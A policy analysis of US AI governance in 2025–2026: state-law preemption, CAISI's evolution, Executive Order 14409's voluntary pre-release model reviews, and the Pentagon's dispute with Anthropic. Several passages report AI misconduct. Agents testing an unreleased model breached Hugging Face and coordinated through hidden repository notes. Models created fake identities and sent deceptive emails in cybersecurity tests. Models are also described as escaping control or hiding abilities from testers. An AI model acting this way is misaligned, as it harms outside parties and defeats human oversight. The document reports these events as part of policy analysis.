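xAI did worse when it sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. Minnesota, unlike Colorado, fought the request in court and did not agree to a pause.

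### The federal bills of 2026

The White House published its framework for a national law in March 2026 and defended preemption by citing the danger of "woke" laws in Democratic states. *Patchwork or Consensus*, an Institute for Family Studies report (Hayden, 2026), gives both Colorado's act and RAISE as examples. The label fits RAISE badly, since that law concerns large-scale harm and doesn't regulate the opinions in a model's output.

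On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

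The preemption covers AI development, so it would threaten SB 53 and RAISE more directly than Colorado's new law, which mostly covers the use of AI in decisions. Frontier developers would face federal checks that Biden's order never imposed, but states would temporarily lose their own laws on the subject.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The 2025 coalition thus partly survived, though its members now had to say what they wanted from a federal law.

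By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter proposal that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The proposal was one of dozens of bills in Congress to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. By early December, Congress appears not to have passed any bill that would preempt state AI laws in general.

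### Why Colorado's law came under attack first

The administration attacked Colorado's law first and hardest. Trump described it in his order, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it, and the FTC used it as its main example. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have challenged SB 53 or RAISE in court by early December. The order's most direct threat to those laws was the FCC's work on a disclosure standard, which depended on a Commerce Department list that was already months late.

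Some Republicans in Congress wanted to override both kinds of state law. In February 2026 Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked the Commerce Department to put both Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act on its list (S&P Global).

Legal convenience may explain part of the difference. Colorado's act mentioned race and sex, so the Justice Department could argue that it violated equal protection and use its right to join the case. The department can't make that argument against SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans. It could still claim that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, but that claim has become harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs were raised in other states. In a post on state AI laws, the investment firm a16z, which backs AI companies, concedes that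 a recent ruling narrowed the doctrine behind such claims but argues that the doctrine still limits what states can do.

SB 53 was also in a stronger political position than Colorado's act, which the state's governor had wanted changed since the day he signed it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and the law spared startups.

The federal government offered a replacement for state AI safety laws but not for state AI discrimination laws, and legal convenience doesn't explain the difference. The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the Senate proposal would both override state safety laws but put federal duties on frontier developers in their place. On discrimination, the administration was attacking Colorado's law while its agencies were abandoning disparate-impact enforcement, so a successful challenge would leave people with less protection and no new federal rule.

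## From the AI Safety Institute to voluntary testing of frontier models

The US AI Safety Institute, the office inside NIST that tested frontier models, kept operating after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. In 2025 it lost staff and was then renamed, and by late 2026 it had stopped publishing test results. But the government examined more new models before release in 2026 than it ever had under Biden, and the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA) took over much of the authority.

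### The rewritten research agreement

In 2024 the institute reached voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Late in 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, mainly for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

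Discrimination wasn't a main subject of those tests. It entered the institute's work more through outside researchers, who became partners by signing a cooperative research agreement. Under Biden, the agreement encouraged them to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025).

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported job cuts that threatened to gut the institute. Yet Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. By mid-March NIST had lost dozens of employees to the government cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk.

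That month Wired reported that NIST had also sent the institute's partners a new version of the research agreement. According to the report, republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows the wording of Trump's January order. It also dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from, and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

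This edit is the most direct evidence that the administration rejected both agendas together. Vance had mostly left discrimination out of his Paris speech, but this edit removed both safety and fairness from a short list of skills. The added phrase shows which meaning of "bias" the administration preferred.

The edit is stronger evidence of a change in wording than of a change in the institute's work. The list described what partners should know and didn't specify which tests the institute had to run. Wired couldn't establish who had ordered the changes or whether they would affect most researchers. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, said the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She wasn't surprised that the plan had to be rewritten for the institute "to continue to exist". If she is right, NIST may have dropped some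 terms so that the work they described could continue.

Testing for dangerous abilities continued under other names, but the institute's fairness work did not. Smith's research documents a kind of bias that the phrase "ideological bias" leaves out. She and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Compared with its answers to standard American and British English, its answers to the other varieties showed 9% less comprehension and 25% more demeaning content. Someone who writes in Indian English would get worse help from a chatbot when applying for a public benefit.

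One researcher who worked with the institute's partners told Wired that the new wording could let algorithms that discriminate by income or other demographics "go unchecked". That prediction is hard to test because NIST had never been the main body checking such algorithms. The agencies that did most of this checking were about to pull back too.

### CAISI and its "demonstrable risks"

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This describes the institute poorly, because it had no power to regulate or censor anyone. In the next sentence, Lutnick promised that AI systems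 would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard, called the language somewhat contradictory, since innovators would be both free of the standards and held to them.

The statement's list of tasks is clearer. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with adversaries' systems and check the latter for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior". It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last task is strange for a testing body, because an office that argues against other countries' rules has a reason to play down any danger that would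 justify them.

The word "demonstrable" presumably excluded risks that the administration considered speculative. In mid-2025 those could have included loss of human control, for which most of the evidence came from experiments. The list doesn't mention fairness or discrimination.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation. His description was fair with regard to dangerous abilities.

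CAISI's best-known publication from its first months was a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested for Communist Party narratives, as the AI Action Plan required, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate ones four times as often as the American models. The center also continued to test American models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports a total of more than 40 evaluations by June 2026.

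### Mythos and the dropped draft

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in Washington because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The same ability could help a hospital fix holes in its network or help a criminal break in through them. Officials therefore had reason to want early access to new models, both to learn what the models could do and to give defenders a head start.

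On May 19 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI and Anthropic on a planned executive order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says the order would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release, and that Trump might sign it on May 21. He dropped the draft that day instead, then signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Participation was already voluntary in the draft, so keeping it voluntary in the final order wasn't a last-minute concession.

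### What Executive Order 14409 does

Most of the order is about defending computers. In its text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to strengthen their own networks and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. He also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would find software flaws and distribute fixes. Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a brief on the order, notes that the intended beneficiaries of the order's cybersecurity tools include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

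Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
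3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be before its public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks and hospitals on September 1 and to the public in October, the government could have it from August 2. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

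Biden's order measured the computing power used to train a model. Measuring what the model can do is better in principle, but Biden's threshold was public, and a company could calculate whether it had crossed it. A company can't run a classified benchmark on its own model, so it has to ask the government whether the model meets the threshold.

Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service found that the process might fail as a result, because major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the problems. The process also collects sensitive details about the most powerful models in federal systems, which would make those systems a target. The order provides no new money.

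The order doesn't name CAISI, the government's main testing center for frontier models, so the center has no assigned role in the new process. The order directs the lead agencies (the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and Homeland Security) to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

### A license requirement ten days later

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the government had never extended export controls to AI models in this way. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 altogether the same day, presumably because it had no quick way to tell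 which users were American.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Before then, officials had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

Commerce's action probably didn't legally contradict the order, although it looks like it did. Trump wrote only that "nothing in this section" authorizes licensing. Commerce relied on other powers, and section 5 of the order leaves agencies' existing authority untouched. The legal basis is hard to assess further because the government didn't publish the letter. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, the main public source was Anthropic's announcement, which said the government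 had cited "national security authorities".

In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article on the change in American policy from the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9. On July 21, Google said that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

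Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the result was a system of "soft compliance". On paper a company can refuse, but it has no real room to do so if the White House decides its model is a national security risk. The Anthropic case supports her view. It also suggests that the government can act fast when it wants to, an advantage over a slow licensing process. But nobody outside knew what Anthropic had to fix or how the government decided it had fixed it. Before the August meeting with companies, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for the criteria.

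### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it didn't publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many people had expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

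Public information about the framework comes mostly from people briefed at a White House meeting on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could be broader than the order's cyber capabilities and might include help with biological weapons. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

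The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This fits the AI Action Plan's support for such models, but it leaves a large gap because the Chinese models that worry Washington most are open. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. It relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

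Another weakness is that officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, while some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened earlier in development. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar breaches. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, recounts that the OpenAI case began in early May, when agents testing an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

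A review in the 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent that. The reported limit on employees' access would help a little, since companies often use a new model internally before anyone outside has examined it, but the limit would apply only during the review.

The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise agree on little. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that only tech companies could read the framework, which it called "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public". Adam Thierer, who had criticized Biden's order for claiming too much authority, now thought Trump's "de facto licensing regime" would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome". Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the job in public. Smaller developers and open-weight developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved"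 models from the big companies.

Their fear resembles Vance's warning in Paris that safety rules might protect incumbents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, while companies that weren't invited to the August meeting couldn't find out what was in the final version. An open process would have been less vulnerable to that objection, even if it had led to the same rules.

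There is a reasonable case for keeping part of this secret. If the government published its benchmark, developers could train models to score below the threshold without making them safer, and detailed results could show attackers which model to use for each task. Neither reason applies to the basic rules, such as who conducts the review or how the government chooses trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

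### The September commitments and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump hosted a White House meeting and lunch on AI, where leading developers made safety commitments billed as "morally binding", meaning no law enforces them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". More than a month later, his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor them, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

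The commitments resembled the voluntary ones the Biden White House obtained in 2023, except that the 2023 commitments included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Trump's request followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose customers and staff, and Congress may become more willing to pass a law. But those pressures work only if someone finds out, and the government had recently stopped publishing the test results that might have revealed a breach.

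On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement came in the week after his meeting with the companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By November the White House said it had formally established the force and that Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Coordination was needed because the August framework had left no single office in charge. Choosing an intelligence official to lead the force also moved AI oversight further from the Commerce Department.

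### The center in November 2026

CAISI, renamed CAISSI that autumn, was poorly funded for an office whose subject had become so prominent. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The center also had no permanent director. In April the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but removed him within days. The Associated Press says that the department fired him, while MeriTalk cites a report that officials asked him to resign. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided on a different direction. His replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also ran the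 center.

The center had stopped publishing its evaluations in June. The Standing reports that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, ordered the halt until agencies had put Executive Order 14409 into practice. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, raised the reports with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The center still published guidance on how to test models, such as the November draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, but not the results for particular models.

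Because of that silence, Americans learned from a foreign government how models from American companies had behaved in testing. Over the summer, the British institute reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result doesn't show how the models behave for ordinary users. That caveat is public too, so readers can judge the finding for themselves.

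Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political appointees might soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is more serious while the results stay secret, because outsiders couldn't tell if a finding had been changed.

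### Compared with Biden's order

The table sets Biden's order beside the arrangement that had taken shape by late 2026.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | The 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities in the order; undefined "national security risks" in the framework |
| Models | Those above a published computing threshold | Closed models above a classified threshold |
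| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and red-team tests | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
| When | From the planning of a training run | Close to release |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports; no power to stop a release | Voluntary access; separate export controls took two models off the market |
| Openness | Public rules; no duty to publish companies' reports | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework, no published evaluations |
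| Fairness | A section on civil rights; "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that red-teaming looks for | Not mentioned in the order |

Biden's order was stronger on paper because it was compulsory, covered more dangers and began earlier, but in practice the Trump administration went further against a single company than Biden ever did. A developer might reasonably prefer Biden's order, under which it could have known in advance what the government wanted.

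Trump's order doesn't mention fairness, bias or discrimination, and neither do the reported contents of the framework, though nobody can check the framework's full text. Reviewers with a month's access to a model could miss even serious discrimination, because the order doesn't direct them to look for it.

### A reversal or a cybersecurity policy?

Those who see a reversal can point to how far the administration moved. In January 2025 Trump ended compulsory reports on frontier models. Eighteen months later his officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6. Yicai describes this as a marked turn away from deregulation. Thierer, who regrets the shift, makes much the same judgment when he complains that Trump might prove more burdensome than Biden. The administration also began to use the language of safety again. On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum requiring AI systems adopted for national security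 work to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service reports. In October federal agencies published advice on what to do when an AI agent escapes its limits.

This can also be read as cybersecurity policy, which presidents of both parties have long pursued, applied to a new tool. Trump opened the June order by praising himself for removing "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, so he evidently saw no reversal. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into AI, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. It also sees the order as broadly continuing the government's reliance on voluntary measures.

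That distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the new benchmark measures how well a model can attack other systems, and powerful cyberattacks were one of the three dangers named in Biden's safety provisions. The other two dangers show the difference between the orders more clearly. A model might be mediocre at hacking but still guide a novice through making a pathogen or hide its abilities from testers. Biden's order would have required the developer to report any such test results if the model was large enough. The text of Trump's order would give the NSA no grounds to designate the model as covered. The August framework might include it, depending on what officials mean by a national security risk, and CAISSI could examine it if the developer agreed.

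The order itself is therefore best read as cybersecurity policy. Officials' actions around it were closer to a reversal, because they delayed the release of American models over what those models might do, the kind of precaution Vance had told other governments to avoid. That summer's incidents then made loss of control hard to dismiss as speculation. By autumn the administration was asking companies to guard against it, but still hadn't required them to.

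## Why both agendas were rejected, and whether for the same reason

By late 2026 the administration was examining frontier models again, while its civil rights agencies were still dropping protections against algorithmic discrimination. If it had rejected both agendas for the same reason, it would probably have treated them the same way afterward. There are five common explanations for the 2025 turn, and each implies that different policies would survive it.

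| Explanation | What should have survived | What should have gone |
|---|---|---|
| The race with China | Chip export controls, protection against theft, tests for military and cyber dangers | Anything that slows American developers |
| Growth through deregulation | Research and voluntary standards | Compulsory rules, starting with the most expensive |
| Safety and fairness rules as censorship | Rules that don't affect what AI tells people | Rules on misinformation, bias and other content |
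| Reversing Biden | Policies older than his presidency | His policies, including harmless ones |
| Lobbying and donations | Whatever the large AI companies wanted or could tolerate | Whatever they opposed |

### Testing the explanations

When the AI Action Plan came out, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and technological power. That goal explains fairly well which safety work survived, since CAISI kept testing for dangers that a rival could exploit. It explains chip policy less well. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a 25% cut for the US government. Sacks had argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so he could defend them as part of the race. But it is hard to see how beating China required the government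 to stop investigating racial gaps in school discipline or car loans.

At a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, who led the Senate push for a moratorium on state AI laws, praised the light regulation of the early internet and warned against AI rules, "even the supposedly benign kind". Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the investment firm a16z, had gone further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". This opposition to regulation would explain the rejection of both agendas, because reporting a training run and checking a hiring program for bias both cost money.

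But the administration also created new burdens by making vendors document their models' neutrality and briefly requiring Anthropic to get an export license. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives websites 48 hours to delete sexual images posted without the subject's consent. Cost also doesn't explain which requirements were cut, since OMB kept its expensive independent reviews and dropped the cheaper comparison between demographic groups.

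Andreessen's manifesto is also one of the clearest statements of the view that the two agendas are one. It describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". In an essay from the same year, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that any system for restricting what AI may say will keep growing, because activists and officials will always demand more censorship. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, similarly listed both "social equity" and "so-called existential risk" among "ideological fixations" at the UN Security Council in September 2025.

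These statements show how influential people saw the two agendas, but the censorship explanation accounts for only part of the record. It fits the instruction to remove references to misinformation from the NIST framework, but not the end of mandatory reports on large training runs, which hadn't limited what a model could say. The government also wrote content rules for the models it buys, which it wouldn't have done if it opposed such rules on principle.

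A desire to reverse Biden's policies explains the actions of January 2025 better than it explains what followed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order that month without giving a reason specific to it. But he left another Biden order, on data centers for AI, in force for six months before replacing it with his own, and OMB kept most of its minimum practices. On discrimination, his officials targeted a reporting rule and a legal doctrine that long predate Biden's presidency, as both are more than 50 years old.

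The AI industry tried to win influence. Andreessen backed Trump's 2024 campaign, and Meta, Amazon and Sam Altman each gave $1 million to the inauguration. Trump also hired people from the industry who already shared its views and so didn't need much lobbying. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at a16z.

But Elon Musk, the largest donor to Trump's campaign, had endorsed California's SB 1047, a safety bill. The moratorium on state laws, a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, lost 99 to 1. By June 2026, some in an industry that had "bet heavily" on Trump wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting. Industry representatives were also wary of pressing the White House for answers, for fear it would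 impose export controls on them.

The history of Executive Order 14409 roughly shows how much influence the industry had. The draft that Trump dropped in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some companies wanted 14 days. Sacks, who had left his post by then, reportedly raised concerns, and the final order allowed 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, wrote that Sacks had "lost the war" despite delaying the order, which Cooksey thought was otherwise much the same as the draft.

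### Two separate disagreements

Each agenda also had its own opponents. Conservative lawyers were fighting disparate impact long before the federal government had an AI policy. In 2009, when the Supreme Court ruled for New Haven firefighters, Justice Antonin Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". Project 2025, a policy plan that the conservative Heritage Foundation organized for the next Republican president, called for an end to disparate-impact liability. Trump would probably have signed his order against the doctrine even if employers had never used AI to screen job applicants.

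On safety, officials mainly doubted the danger. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's model had improved itself fast enough to leave the others behind. Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) was "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Dislike of regulation and of Biden's policies hurt both agendas, but the rest of the opposition to each had a different source. The administration saw AI safety precautions as waste because it thought the danger was imaginary. Evidence can change that view, which is roughly what happened after Mythos showed how well a model could hack. Evidence of discrimination has had no such effect, because the administration objects to the legal doctrine itself, however large the gaps between groups. This difference explains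 why only the safety agenda recovered.

### Sacks's charges against Anthropic

The administration merged the two agendas more fully in its language than in its reasons for rejecting them. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's cofounder and head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and wanted companies to be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

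Sacks answered on X on October 14, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Vance had made the same argument about incumbents in Paris, and Sacks applied it to one company. In a later post Sacks described an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states".

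Sacks was right that Anthropic supported state regulation, since it had endorsed California's SB 53. But that law is about catastrophic risk, not "woke" AI, and it spares startups. No single company could have been mainly responsible for the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Dario Amodei, its chief executive, rebutted the charges and aligned himself with Vance's views (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness the following month, so a company whose head of policy had warned about dangerous AI ended up having to show that its chatbot wasn't left-wing.

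### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, during negotiations over a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

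Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy with a section on "responsible AI". It rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'", which it linked to DEI, and required contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days (Defense One, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*, 2026). In a speech three days after signing it, Hegseth said "gone are the days of equitable AI". He added that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight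 wars" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He treated fairness and limits on weapons as the same kind of obstacle.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a category meant mainly for foreign saboteurs, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs it.

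Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI catastrophe. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

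Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned race, sex or DEI. Trump was using "woke" to describe a company that set moral limits on what the government could do with its product. Officials also kept negotiating. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

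### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The San Francisco case, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case. She blocked the government's measures on March 26, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

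On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "hostile manner through the press".

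The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails. The majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

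As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably grant the request.

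The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. If that is right, a company with no views on AI catastrophe would have been excluded for the same refusal, and the dispute was about who controls military technology. Lin found retaliation, which makes Anthropic's public advocacy much more important in explaining the exclusion. She also had more to judge, including the two social media posts, where the hostility was most obvious.

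### Divisions on the right

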